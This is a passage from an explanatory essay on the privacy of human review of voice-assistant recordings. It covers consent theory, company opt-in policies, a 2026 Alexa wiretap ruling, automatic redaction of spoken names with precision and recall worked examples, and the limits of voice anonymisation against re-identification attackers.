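Which recordings people may hear depends on what makes the listening wrong. Exposure itself does not seem to be the wrong, because someone who knowingly donates recordings of her own arguments has been exposed but not wronged. If it were, a company could put things right only by not listening. If the wrong is a broken expectation, clear notice would fix it. In 2019 Siri answered the question "are you always listening?" with "I only listen when you're talking to me", which the contractor called false. AppleInsider objects that Apple had told customers for years that it manually reviewed some queries, and that the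 real complaint was therefore about unclear disclosure. But The Guardian found that Apple's consumer-facing privacy documents did not explicitly mention people listening. If the wrong is a lack of consent, even perfect notice is not enough, because a person can know about a practice without having agreed to it.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers a way to connect these complaints. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argued that every social setting has norms about which information is appropriate to reveal there and where it may go next, and that a practice violates privacy when it breaks either kind of norm. For example, patients tell doctors about their illnesses, and a doctor may discuss an illness with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she described a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about,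 the type of information and the terms on which it passes.

Removing an account name changes little on her list. It makes it harder to tell whom the information is about, though not in Ruth Dunmore's clip. The information there is still medical, the recipient is still a stranger with no part in her care, and she still spoke on the understanding that her message was for the clinic. The mismatch is greater with an accidental recording, because the speaker never sent the company anything.

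Changing norms pose a difficulty for Nissenbaum. Many people now know that companies review recordings, and if expectations follow what companies do, any practice becomes acceptable once people are used to it. She answers that existing norms deserve only a presumption in their favour, which a new practice can overcome by serving important values better. Companies may therefore argue that transcription does enough good.

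### The speakers who stand to gain

The best argument for letting people hear recordings is that recognisers understand some speakers badly. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers. Recognisers have changed a great deal since, so the gap may be different in 2026. An error rate of 35% makes an assistant close to useless, which matters most to people who can't easily type. Training recognisers on correctly transcribed recordings of similar speakers is an obvious way to reduce the error rate.

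The same people may also face more of the risk. Dubois and colleagues noticed that several accidental activations followed words spoken with a heavy accent or in a low voice, and that the Spanish dialogue in *Narcos* caused many. They didn't measure the effect of accents separately.

This argument supports listening to requests that the assistant misunderstood, but not transcribing a private conversation that it should not have recorded. Teaching the detector what isn't a wake word is a reasonable reason to want accidental recordings, but there are other ways to do it. Schönherr and colleagues published more than 1,000 verified false triggers without recording anyone's home. They took some from broadcasts and speech collections, and made others by synthesising words that sound like the wake word. Samsung's filter learns from users' reactions without anyone labelling the recordings by hand.

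### Opt-out, opt-in and paid recordings

Before the 2019 reports, Apple's customers could keep their recordings from graders only by turning Siri off, while Amazon and Google let customers opt out of some uses. MacRumors' *Apple Suspends Program That Lets Employees Listen to Siri Recordings* (2019) reported that Apple suspended its grading programme at the start of August. Later that month, in a statement reproduced in Apple World Today's *Apple issues statement about Siri's privacy protections*, Apple said it would stop keeping audio by default and ask customers to opt in. It added the choice in iOS 13.2. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, reported that Google restarted its review in September 2019 with users' consent, while Amazon only added an opt-out.

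The three companies still differ in the same way in 2026:

| Company | Can people listen to audio if the customer does nothing? | What the customer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes, to what it calls an extremely small sample | Can opt out of human review |
| Apple | No, but people may read some transcripts of Siri requests | Can opt in to audio review, which only Apple's employees carry out |
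| Google Assistant | No, but people may read some conversations as text | Can turn on an audio setting that is off by default |

Apple's opt-in is broader than it may appear. One switch covers Siri, Dictation and Translate, and Apple stores audio, transcripts and related data from all three. That data can include the device's approximate location at the time of the request, so Apple still stores some of the location data that troubled the contractor, in a coarser form.

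According to eMarketer's *Siri's privacy-first AI upgrade gives Apple a trust advantage*, Google lets customers delete their activity automatically after 3, 18 or 36 months, and Amazon deletes recordings and transcripts on request. Neither deletion option stops a transcriber from hearing a clip the day after the customer speaks.

An opt-out produces the largest and most varied sample, but mainly because most people never look at the setting, so not opting out is poor evidence that they agree. Opting in is better evidence if the company says plainly that a person may listen and that the clips may include recordings made by accident.

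Opting in concentrates the listening on fewer people, which companies rarely mention. If a company wants to review 0.2% of all requests and 5% of its customers volunteer, it has to review 4% of the volunteers' requests. A household that makes ten requests a day would have about 146 clips heard each year, compared with seven if the company sampled everyone. A transcriber who hears that many clips from one home has a much better chance of working out whose it is. The company can reduce this risk by capping the number of clips it takes from each household, and it should tell volunteers the number before they agree.

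Volunteers may also differ from other customers. If people with poorly recognised accents are less willing to opt in, the recogniser will continue to work poorly for them. Paying these people to record speech is the cleanest solution, because they know when they are recording and can choose what to say. But paid speech may lack the noise and hesitation of real use. A company could use paid recordings to fill in missing accents and a smaller opt-in sample to check that the recogniser still works in ordinary use.

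### People who never agreed

The owner of a smart speaker can agree to let people hear recordings of her own voice, but she has no authority to agree on behalf of her dinner guests. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington had to consider a legal version of this issue in March 2026, because Amazon claims that its terms bind everyone who uses Alexa under the owner's account.

Judge Lasnik dismissed the named plaintiffs' consumer protection claim because Amazon had disclosed that accidental activations happen, and undisputed evidence showed that no person had reviewed the plaintiffs' own accidental recordings. But he let three people who had not registered a device continue with wiretap claims over such recordings. He held that using a device somebody else bought does not by itself bind a person to the buyer's contract. One of the three, Lorlie Tesoriero, had set up a voice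 profile on the Alexa device her husband installed, but that did not prove she knew it could record her private conversations. Another plaintiff lost his claim because he had bought the device with his wife and authorised her to register it for both of them.

The judge also held that Tesoriero had impliedly consented to any accidental recordings made after she sued, because by then she knew about them and kept living with the device. Even if the ruling is legally sound, this consent is weak, because she could have refused only by getting rid of her husband's speaker or leaving home.

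Children can't give meaningful consent to a stranger listening, and many won't understand that the speaker keeps anything. A parent can decide for her own children, within the limits of children's privacy law, but not for a friend who comes to play. A child who tells a speaker a secret trusts it in a way that few adults would, and a company shouldn't take advantage of that trust to get training data, even if nobody could identify the child.

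A cautious programme would start with deliberate requests from adults who have opted in, and use software to remove clips that seem accidental or contain a child or a second voice. The software can count voices without recognising whose they are, which raises fewer legal problems than matching guests against voiceprints. The company would lose some useful recordings, particularly from busy kitchens, but could replace some of them by paying whole households to record, with every member's agreement. When the software misses a clip it should have removed, the transcriber needs a button that stops playback and deletes the clip, and the time spent on it shouldn't count against the transcriber's targets.

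None of these measures protects people whom the speaker only mentions. When Ruth Dunmore leaves her message for the clinic, her device's settings give Dr Pallister no way to consent, and software that counts voices won't detect him. To keep a clip like hers, the company has to remove his name before anyone listens.

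## Removing spoken names and numbers before anyone listens

Nobody can ask Dr Pallister for his consent, but software can silence his name before a transcriber hears Ruth Dunmore's clip. Redaction means silencing, covering or replacing the identifying words in a recording or transcript. The software relies on a speech recogniser to find the names, and it works fairly well on clear speech and common names. But companies often send clips to people because a recogniser did badly on them, so redaction is weakest on many of the clips that people are most likely to hear.

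### How the software finds and silences a name

Most systems follow the sequence that Cohn and colleagues set out at Google in 2019:

1. A recogniser transcribes the clip.
2. A tagger, a program that labels words by type, marks the names, numbers and addresses in the transcript.
3. An aligner works out when each marked word starts and ends in the recording.
4. An editor silences that stretch, covers it with noise or puts other speech in its place.

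In Ruth Dunmore's clip, the tagger should mark her name, Dr Pallister's and Tom's. The aligner might then place her name between 0.3 and 1.1 seconds, and the editor would silence that stretch. The software also has to remove the names from any machine transcript on the transcriber's screen, or the transcriber could still read them. The transcriber types a placeholder for each silenced name and has no spelling to look up, so redaction also prevents the web searches that Google's Dutch-language transcribers had to make.

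A company should keep the transcripts on its own machines while it removes names and numbers. The system in *Task-adaptive anonymisation enables privacy-preserving sharing of clinical speech data* (2026) runs a language model locally for that reason. The model tags the words to remove, and the system covers them with noise.

### Where each step goes wrong

The speech recogniser may transcribe a name wrongly. If it turns "Dr Pallister's kidney clinic" into "doctor palace does kidney clinic", the tagger finds no name to mark, so the name stays in the audio and the transcriber hears it.

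The speech recogniser may also leave words out, so the tagger has no text to work on. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested current dictation systems on recordings of 107 people whispering. Four systems lost between 7% and 31% of the whispered words, while six others lost under 2%. Ordinary accuracy scores would not have revealed this. In a smaller test with one speaker, two systems had word error rates of 7.4% and 7.3% on English read in a quiet room, but 34.7% and 8.8% on whispers. A company should therefore test recognisers on difficult clips before choosing one for redaction.

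Taggers miss names that are also ordinary words, such as Rose or Mark, and flag harmless words as names. In *AegisVox*, Singh, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) ran a language model on 219 written queries that contained nothing to remove, and it flagged something in 48. A tagger also finds only the types of information on its list. In *Anonymization, Not Elimination*, Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used one with categories for people, places, organisations and other names, but none for phone numbers.

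If the aligner is slightly off, the beginning or end of a name stays audible. An earlier system from the same team at Oracle, described in *RedactOR* (Singh, Dzialo and colleagues, 2025), silences an extra 100 to 200 milliseconds at the edges of each marked word. Some recognisers don't supply usable timings. With one whose transcripts were about as accurate as its rivals', *AegisVox* made only 2 of 481 planned replacements in one setup and 3 of 596 in another.

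*RedactOR* offers a partial remedy for words the recogniser misses. A second program looks for stretches where somebody is speaking but the recogniser has produced no text, and a language model uses the surrounding words to predict whether the gap holds an identifier. For example, the gap in "It's [gap], I can't make" probably holds one. On the company's internal recordings, this second pass raised the share of identifiers found by about 10%.

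### Precision and recall

Two measures describe how well redaction software works:

Precision = identifiers removed / all stretches removed

Recall = identifiers removed / all identifiers in the clips

Suppose a set of clips contains 100 spoken identifiers. The software silences 90 stretches, of which 72 are identifiers and 18 are harmless words. Its recall is 72% (72/100) and its precision is 80% (72/90).

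Recall matters more for privacy, because each identifier the software misses reaches a transcriber, whereas a false alarm only removes a few words from the company's training data. Researchers often combine the two measures into an F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, which is about 76% here. A method can have a high F1 despite poor recall. In *RedactOR*'s comparison on 100 written clinical notes, one method had an F1 of 79% but missed a third of the identifiers, while another had an F1 of 71% but missed just 17%.

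Even high recall can leave many people exposed if each recording contains several identifiers. *RedactOR* found 95% of the identifiers in those notes but scored only 79% on all-or-nothing recall, which gives no credit if the software misses even one. Ruth Dunmore's clip contains three names. If the software had a 72% chance of removing each name independently, it would remove all three only 37% of the time (0.72 × 0.72 × 0.72).

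### How many identifiers get through

In this illustrative example, 500 of 10,000 clips contain one spoken identifier each. The recogniser transcribes 80% of these identifiers correctly, the tagger finds 90% of those, and the aligner and editor never fail. The software therefore removes 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the identifiers and leaves 140. If the recogniser transcribes only 50% correctly because the clips are hard to transcribe, 275 remain.

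| | Recogniser gets 80% right | Recogniser gets 50% right |
|---|---|---|
| Clips with a spoken identifier | 500 | 500 |
| Recogniser writes it correctly | 400 | 250 |
| Tagger marks it and editor removes it | 360 | 225 |
| Identifier still audible | 140 | 275 |
| Still audible if the tagger also marks half of the misheard ones | 90 | 150 |

The main calculation assumes that the tagger never marks a misheard name, which is too pessimistic. If the recogniser writes "Palliser" for "Pallister", the tagger will probably still mark it, and the editor will silence the right part of the recording. The last row shows the result if the tagger marks half of the misheard identifiers. No one seems to have published the actual share for voice-assistant clips, so a company would have to measure it.

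Redaction is worth doing even in the worst case. A transcriber who hears 1,000 of these clips in a shift would hear 50 identifiers without redaction and about 28 with it. But 28 a shift is too many for the company to call the clips anonymous. Under the EDPB's draft rule on mixed datasets, the clips that still contain identifiers could make the whole set personal data.

### Whether recognisers really get names wrong

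The evidence that speech recognisers miss words is strongest for unusual words. *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (2026) reports that one recogniser missed 1.5% of the common words in a set of audiobook recordings and 32.9% of the very rare ones. On a second set, of read sentences, it missed 3.2% and 66.7%, though that set had only 60 very rare words. Many rare words aren't names, but Apple researchers Pusateri, Walia and colleagues (2024) report in *Retrieval Augmented Correction of Named Entity Speech Recognition Errors* that recognisers still have a significant error rate on names that seldom appear in their training data.

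Names are harder for speech recognisers than some identifiers, such as dates, but easier than others, such as phone numbers. *Earnings-21* (2021) tested commercial recognisers on business recordings and found that the names of people, organisations and facilities were among the hardest items, while dates and times were among the easiest. *CoSE-E* (2026) found error rates in English business speech of 7.7% for dates, 14.7% for names, 22.6% for addresses and 28.6% for phone numbers.

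Names may be left audible more often than phone numbers, even though the recogniser's error rate is higher for phone numbers. If the recogniser gets one digit wrong, it still outputs a string of digits, which the tagger can mark. A surname can be wrongly transcribed as ordinary words, which the tagger can miss.

On easy recordings, speech recognisers make few mistakes of any kind. Eight of the eleven systems that Mansoor and colleagues tested had word error rates below 10% on English that one person read aloud in a quiet room. Redaction should therefore work well for a customer who speaks clearly and has a common name, such as John Smith.

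Customers with names the recogniser hasn't learned get less protection. *AfriNames* (2023) reports that most recognisers "butcher" African names. In Rajasekhar, Pohlhausen and colleagues' *Is Word Error Rate Enough?* (2026), a recogniser identified 60% of the names and other key terms it had met in training and 13% of those it had not. The researchers had deliberately blurred the speech, so both rates are far lower than on normal recordings, but the difference between them is striking. They also propose a measure that a company could use to check its own recogniser, the named entity error rate:

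NEER = (S + D) / N

S and D count substitutions and deletions, as in the word error rate, but only among the N words in the reference that belong to names, places, dates and similar items. If a test set has 200 such words and the recogniser substitutes 40 and drops 20, its NEER is 30%, whatever its overall word error rate.

The company could redact with a larger, slower recogniser than the one that failed, or with several. This would help, but recognisers tend to fail on the same words. In *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, all three recognisers missed the same 21.6% of very rare audiobook words, so adding the other two to the first would have caught only about a third of the words it missed.

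A list of likely names is a more promising aid. Pusateri and colleagues searched a database for names that resembled the recogniser's output and had a language model use them to correct the transcript. This cut word errors by 33% to 39% on synthetic requests for obscure music. A company could do the same with the customer's own name and contact list before it cuts the clip's link to the account. That list might well include Tom, and perhaps Dr Pallister.

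The company could also withhold every clip in which the recogniser had low confidence in a word. That would protect people well, but it would remove most of the clips the company wanted transcribers to correct.

### How tagging holds up on poor transcripts

The test closest to voice-assistant use had 6,281 headset recordings of English voice commands. Kacprzak and colleagues trained five taggers to find mentions of people, email addresses, dates, times, places and relationships, then ran them on perfect transcripts and on a speech recogniser's output. The recogniser processed speech in pieces up to 1.3 seconds long and had a word error rate of 24%. The taggers' F1 scores fell from between 83% and 88% on the perfect transcripts to between 48% and 55% on the recogniser's output.

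That drop exaggerates the loss of privacy, because the score counts a misspelled name as an error even if the tagger marked it. A second score, which gives partial credit for near misses, fell from 85–90% to 63–69%. Software that waited for the whole clip would probably do better than software working on fragments. Even so, taggers that were nearly as good as one could hope on correct text were mediocre on the kind of text they would actually receive.

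Roller, Czehmann and colleagues (2026), in *DialogPII*, found a much smaller loss. They generated 147 dialogues, such as emergency calls and therapy sessions, in each of 11 languages, including Arabic, Finnish, Hindi and Turkish. They turned the dialogues into synthetic speech, transcribed it with the recogniser Whisper, and trained a tagger to find 19 types of personal information. The tagger's average F1 fell from 89.3% on the written dialogues to 85.5% on the transcripts, counting partial overlaps as correct.

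The two results are compatible. Synthetic speech is clear, and a long dialogue gives the tagger plenty of context, while a voice command may be only five words long. When Roller and colleagues ran the transcript-trained tagger on ten real phone calls between friends and relatives, in English and German, its F1 fell to 72.6%. Ignoring confusions between types, it was 83.5%. This score is fairer for redaction, where it doesn't matter whether the tagger labels a postcode as a code or a location. Results also varied by language, with corresponding scores on the written dialogues of 95.1% in English and 82.9% in Arabic.

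### Systems that work directly on audio

A system that looks for identifiers directly in the audio might avoid the recogniser's mistakes. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) compared the usual pipeline with single models that go from audio to tagged text. The pipelines typically produced more accurate text, even in cases where they were worse at finding names, so a direct system can be better at redaction despite being worse at transcription. But the single models still transcribe the speech, and the test counted a name only if the model spelled it correctly.

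Models that accept both sound and text can also check another program's work. *Role-guided Speaker Deletion Verification in Clinical Psychiatry Speech Recordings* (2026) describes a test on 48 psychiatric sessions from which software was supposed to have deleted everything the patient said. A combination of audio and text models searched the recordings for speech the software had missed. It had a recall of 87% and a precision of 33%, so about two in three of its alarms were false.

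Those would be poor results for a hospital that needs complete recordings, but a transcription programme can discard two harmless clips to catch one that identifies somebody. The experiment concerned whole utterances, so the figures may not apply to names. The researchers note that the ambiguous cases were the same difficult stretches of speech that the first program had failed to handle.

### A recogniser can't learn names it never hears

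Silencing names makes the recordings less useful for one of the things companies most want from them. The doctor–patient experiment in *End-to-end speech recognition modeling from de-identified data* measured the cost by training the same recogniser on the recordings with and without the identifying words:

| Training data | Word error rate | F1 on common first names | F1 on days and months | F1 on numbers |
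|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 11.8% | 77.0% | 96.4% | 96.9% |
| Identifying words silenced | 12.1% | 21.4% | 59.9% | 95.1% |
| Sentences with identifiers replaced by synthetic speech | 12.2% | 58.7% | 91.3% | 95.2% |

Silencing identifiers barely changed the word error rate, because they made up so few of the words. A company that looked only at that rate would conclude that redaction did almost no harm, even though its assistant could no longer understand "Call Laura". The assistant could still understand numbers, because people also say them in sentences that identify nobody.

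The damage could also compound if a company trains its next recogniser on silenced clips and then uses it to redact the following batch, because the software would miss more names than before. The company could avoid this by keeping a separate recogniser for redaction, but that recogniser would still need training data that contains names.

### Putting a different name in its place

The table's last row shows the results of the usual remedy. The researchers replaced each identifier with a random one of the same type, so that "Michael" might become "John", and generated the whole sentence with a synthetic voice. This recovered about two thirds of the loss on first names and most of the loss on dates.

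Those results probably overstate how well the method works. Doctors, who wore the microphone, spoke most of the identifiers, and close speech is easier to imitate than a voice from across a kitchen. The researchers also tested only common first names, because most surnames in the test recordings had never appeared in the training data. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how the method handles names like Dunmore and Pallister.

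Newer editing software can change a name within a real recording. Singh and colleagues' *AegisVox* tested how reliably this works, using 601 planned replacements from 208 medical conversations. These came from a set of English and French recordings, all simulated or without real patients. A language model judged the results using transcripts from two speech recognisers. With the better of two editing programs, the new name was present in 89% of cases and the original remained in 4.7%. With the other program, the figures were 75% and 3.5%. The model's verdict on whether the original remained was unclear in another 40 and 92 cases respectively, so the true leakage could be higher. The percentages cover only identifiers that the system had already found.

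In one conversation, one speaker gave her name as Doris and the other answered, "So Doris". The system changed the first "Doris" to "Nina" and left the second. A careful listener could work out the real name from the mismatch.

When the software misses something, realistic replacements hide it better than silence or beeps do. A listener can't easily tell a missed name from plausible substitutes, but would know that the only name left among beeps is real. How well this works depends on how the software chooses the substitutes. *BRATsynthetic* (2022), a tool for written medical records, varies the substitute for a person within a document, because a missed real name would stand out if the same substitute appeared everywhere else. In audio, the edited words must also sound like the rest of the clip.

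A transcript used for training has to match the edited recording. If the transcript includes "Nina" but the edited speech doesn't, the recogniser learns to match the name to the wrong sounds. Xiao and colleagues therefore tested their edited speech by training recognisers on it from scratch, which is more informative than checking whether an existing recogniser can transcribe it. They also warn that replacing words with silence or noise makes the recording discontinuous, while regenerating all the speech discards the speaker's original sound and style. Replacing only the identifying words with new speech is the best compromise for a voice-assistant company that checks the results, but the edited recordings can't teach a recogniser how real customers pronounce their own names.

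### A first pass by a small trusted team

People can catch names and numbers that the software misses. A company could have a few vetted employees listen first and mark these identifiers, then send the edited clips to a larger group of transcribers. This is a real improvement when the larger group works for an outside firm with high staff turnover.

Redaction of this kind protects people only from later listeners, because whoever marks the names still hears everything. At 1,000 clips per shift, 10,000 clips would take ten shifts, and a team that listens closely enough to mark every name could transcribe the clips at the same time. There would then be little reason to send them to anyone else. In the doctor–patient study, people transcribed the recordings and marked the identifiers by hand before software silenced them. Baril, Cardinal and Koerich (2022), in *Named Entity Recognition for Audio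 De-Identification*, also began with existing transcripts of their French recordings, but their software reached an F1 of only 76.9%.

Using a trusted team makes more sense if it hears only the clips that software flags as suspicious, plus a random sample of the rest to measure what the software misses. The team will make mistakes too. Two people who marked the personal information in the English *DialogPII* dialogues had an agreement score of 0.87, where 1 is perfect, even though they worked from text and had no quota of clips to finish.

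### What still identifies someone without a name

Even if the software removes every name and number from Ruth Dunmore's clip, the transcriber still hears that someone can't make a kidney clinic on Tuesday. Few strangers could identify her from that, but a colleague who knows she has Tuesdays off for treatment might.

Some clips can identify a person even without names or numbers. "I'm the only vet on the island" identifies the speaker to anyone who knows which island, and a question about an illness that affects a few dozen people in the country may identify the patient to a relative. Most taggers would leave both untouched. *DialogPII* is unusual in marking professions and relationships, but it reports covering indirect identifiers only partly, because annotators find it hard to mark them consistently. Whether "vet" identifies anyone depends on how many vets there are nearby, which neither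 the tagger nor the transcript can show. Language models can use such details at scale, as Wen and Li showed when models identified people from interviews with the names masked.

In *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio*, Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues (2025) showed that vocabulary, grammar and favourite phrases can also identify people across long telephone conversations. Rewording what people said was an effective defence, but a speech recogniser has to learn from the words they actually used. A ten-word request contains little personal style, so the risk arises mostly when many clips share one code. Giving each clip its own code reduces that risk without changing the words.

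The company could also silence the words for the illness, the day and the time in Ruth Dunmore's message. That would leave "It's", "I can't make" and a few prepositions, which would be almost useless for training a speech recogniser. Her neighbours would still recognise her voice.

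## Disguising the voice

Redaction removes words, so it can't stop a neighbour from recognising a speaker's voice, or a program from matching it to a video the speaker has posted online. Voice anonymisation software is meant to prevent this by replacing the voice with an artificial one. It keeps the words, including any names that nobody has removed. When the strongest methods are used, a matching program does little better than guessing. However, these methods also make the clips nearly useless for transcription, and the methods that suit transcription protect the speaker less.

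### How software recognises a speaker

A speaker recognition program turns a recording into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that describes the voice and, as far as possible, ignores the words. The program learns from recordings of many people to produce similar lists for one speaker and dissimilar lists for different speakers. To compare two recordings, it usually calculates the cosine similarity of their lists:

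similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom line corrects for the size of the numbers. Suppose the lists had only three numbers, with (2, 1, 2) for Ruth Dunmore's clip, (4, 2, 3) for her video and (1, −2, 1) for a stranger. Compared with the clip, the video would score 0.99 and the stranger 0.27. The program reports a match if the score is above a threshold.

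Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false rejections. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two are equally common. If, at some threshold, a program rejects 50 of 1,000 same-person pairs and accepts 50 of 1,000 different-person pairs, its EER is 5%. A high EER is good for the speaker because the program is less able to link recordings to the same person.

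An EER of 50% means that the program does no better than chance. If the scores contain no information about who is speaking, true pairs and false pairs pass any threshold equally often. If 30% of each pass, for example, the program makes 30% false matches and 70% false rejections. The two error rates are equal only when half of each pass, which makes both rates 50%.

### How the disguise works

Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*, describe several dozen anonymisation systems. Many of them follow roughly these steps:

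1. Extract what the person said, as a sequence of speech sounds or of codes that stand for them.
2. Extract the melody of the speech, mainly its pitch and sometimes its loudness and timing.
3. Replace the speaker's embedding with that of an artificial voice. One system picks 100 voices at random from the 200 in its collection that least resemble the speaker, and averages them.
4. Use a speech synthesiser to build new audio from the sounds, the melody and the artificial voice.

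These ingredients are hard to separate because the description of the sounds usually carries traces of the voice. Some systems therefore allow only a limited set of codes for the sounds. This removes small personal differences, much as rounding removes small differences between numbers.

Pitch shifting is much simpler. It raises or lowers the existing voice without rebuilding it, so most of the voice's distinctive features remain. The most similar method with published results moves the voice's resonances, the frequencies that the throat and mouth amplify. It raises each frequency, measured in units of about 2,500 Hz, to a random power between 0.5 and 0.9. With a power of 0.8, a resonance at 510 Hz moves to about 700 Hz.

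The altered speech sounds different, but software can still recognise the speaker almost as well as before. Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues report in *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* that the equal error rate for speaker verification was 3.9% on the original speech and 4.7% on the altered speech. The alteration also raised a speech recogniser's word error rate from 1.8% to 10%. A company that says it "distorts" the audio should therefore explain how.

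### The VoicePrivacy Challenge 2024

A group of speech researchers has run the VoicePrivacy Challenge, a contest for voice anonymisation systems, since 2020. In 2024, 13 teams entered 36 systems. The organisers measured privacy and word errors on LibriSpeech, a collection of people reading English audiobooks aloud. The privacy test used 1,496 disguised clips from 40 speakers. They measured emotion on 12 hours of conversations performed by ten actors.

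The contest's organisers assumed that an "attacker", meaning anyone who tries to work out who is speaking, has other recordings of each target and a copy of the anonymisation software. The attacker disguises those recordings too, and trains a speaker recognition program on about 360 hours of disguised speech from 921 other people.

| Speech | EER | Word error rate | Emotions identified correctly |
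|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.6% | 1.9% | 71% |
| Converted to text, then read out by a synthetic voice | 49.5% | 3.8% | 31% |
| Random mixture of that method and a weaker one | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47% |
| Rebuilt from compressed audio codes, with emotion preserved | 40.4% | 3.2% | 61% |
| Blended from several other speakers, with emotion preserved | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61% |

Random guessing among the four emotions would be right 25% of the time, so the most private system removed nearly all the emotion. That matters little for transcription but more for a reviewer judging whether somebody meant to address the assistant, because tone of voice is often the best clue.

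Only six systems had an EER above 40%, and the makers of two of them broke the rules. One of the two was the system in the table that uses compressed audio codes. Its makers had not disguised the attacker's training recordings in the same way as the test clips. This may have weakened the attacker and made the system look more private than it was.

### Attackers who train on disguised speech

A naive attacker compares a disguised clip with an ordinary recording of the suspect. The clip's artificial voice makes the two differ, so the attacker finds no match even if the speaker is the same. That failure is weak evidence of how much of the speaker's identity is left in the clip.

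A better attacker runs the suspect's recordings through the same disguising software, so that both sides of the comparison have artificial voices. The attacker then trains a speaker-recognition program on thousands of disguised clips with known speakers, so that it relies on features that survive the disguise, such as pauses or the rise and fall of the pitch. A company that tests its software only against an attacker who skips these steps may find an equal error rate (EER) near 50%, which is about as good as guessing, and wrongly conclude that its clips are safe.

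Even the 2024 contest's attacker was weaker than it could have been. In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025), 11 teams tried to break seven of the systems, including four that had scored above 40%. The best attacks cut the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points. Most of these attacks used programs already trained to recognise ordinary voices and then adapted to the disguised ones. The organisers concluded that they had overestimated the protection, but that the best systems still gave "moderate protection", with EERs above 25%. The conclusion of their 2026 paper puts the EERs of four leading systems under 20%, but this conflicts with the paper's discussion section, so the 2025 figure is probably right.

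At an EER of 25%, an attacker with ten suspects would keep the real speaker three times out of four and would wrongly keep, on average, about two of the nine innocent people. A shortlist of three would not prove who spoke, but it would be enough for a suspicious employer to act on. With a million customers, the same program would produce about 250,000 false matches, so the protection depends heavily on how many suspects the attacker starts with.

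The contest's 2026 edition uses a stronger attacker, described in *DAST* (Arefeen, Miao and colleagues, 2026). It trains first on about 9,000 hours of speech altered by various voice converters, then on the output of the system under attack. *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (2026) compares this attacker with the earlier one on the same two systems. With the new attacker, the EER fell from about 30% to 14% on one system and from about 34% to 21% on the other. Part of the drop may come from a change in the test, which now includes male-female pairs, but most of it probably comes from the stronger attacker.

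The EER is also an average, so it can hide the fact that the disguise barely protects a few people. *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* (2026) examined systems from the 2024 contest with a measure that includes the worst cases and found leaks that the EER did not show.

### What survives in rhythm and word choice

Systems that convert speech to text and back are the best at hiding who is speaking. *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* (2026) explains that a transcript contains none of the speaker's tone, pitch or timing, so an attacker who still identifies the speaker must be using the words.

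Miao and colleagues' plan happens to include a good test of how much rhythm and melody reveal about who is speaking. Two of its systems convert speech to text and back to speech, in French, Spanish, English and German. One also carries over the original pitch, loudness and timing, after randomly altering the pitch and loudness. In the other, the synthesiser generates all three. The average EER was 11.8% for the system that kept them and 40.5% for the one that didn't. People's timing and intonation evidently identify them quite well, even in someone else's voice.

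The system without the original melody had an EER of only 23% in English, compared with about 46% to 47% in the other three languages. The plan doesn't explain the difference, though word choice is a plausible reason. In *You Are What You Say*, Gaznepoglu, Leschanowsky and Aloradi (2025) attacked the English contest data using only the text. Their program's EER averaged 35% and was as low as 2% for some speakers. *VoxATtack* (2025) found that adding the text also improves an ordinary attack based on sound.

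These results may not apply to voice assistants. The text attack relied on related keywords that recur for a speaker because of how LibriSpeech was compiled. For example, someone reading a novel aloud presumably repeats the characters' names. A request for a timer has no such keywords, but a customer who says "Call Tom" every evening does repeat a name. As with the telephone conversations that Aggazzotti and colleagues studied, the risk comes mainly from having many clips from one person.

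The strongest recent systems mostly use the text route or an existing synthesiser:

- Kacprzak and colleagues combined it with the removal of spoken identifiers. Their system had EERs of 44% to 48% against an attacker trained much like the one in the 2026 contest. It adds only about 0.7 seconds of delay, so it could disguise speech as it arrives. Its word error rate was 11.4%, and it preserved almost no emotion.
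- *Your Voice Cloning System is Secretly a Voice Anonymizer* (2026) reports near-optimal EERs in seven languages from XTTSv2, a voice-cloning model that anyone can download, without retraining it. A company may not need to build its own system.
- *DP-VOXLET* (2026) reached 41.2% on the 2024 test with a method that comes with a mathematical guarantee of privacy, which none of the 2024 entries had.

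### Why the best disguise is wrong for transcription

Disguising a clip by converting it to text and back can hide the errors that the company hires transcribers to find. In the earlier example, a customer asks for the weather in Austin and gets the weather in Boston. If the company disguises that clip, the recogniser outputs "Boston" and the synthetic voice clearly says "Boston". The transcriber cannot hear the error and types "Boston" too.

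Using a better speech recogniser for the disguise doesn't help much, because if its text is good enough to replace the recording, the company could use that text as the transcript without paying anyone to listen.

A transcription programme therefore needs a disguise that passes on the sounds of the speech rather than a recogniser's guess at the words. The 2026 attacker does better against disguises of this kind, and they also introduce errors. *Anonymizing Speech* (2023) gives an example in which a recogniser got the words "rainbow is" wrong in a disguised recording. The researcher listened to the recording and found that the disguise had mispronounced them.

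*ASR ensembling for phoneme intelligibility evaluation of speech anonymizers* (Ménestrel, Möller and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of how well people understand disguised speech. About 100 native English speakers heard single words and, for each one, chose between two words that differ by one sound, such as "back" and "bag". The published score is right answers minus wrong ones, which the table below converts into the share of wrong answers. The other columns come from Miao and colleagues.

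| Speech | Wrong word chosen by listeners | Recogniser's word error rate | EER, 2026 attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1% | 1.8% | 3.9% |
| Shifted resonances | 13.9% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Rebuilt from written speech sounds | 14.8% | 4.3% | 16.9% |
| Rebuilt from compressed audio codes | 7.4% | 5.9% | 14.3% |
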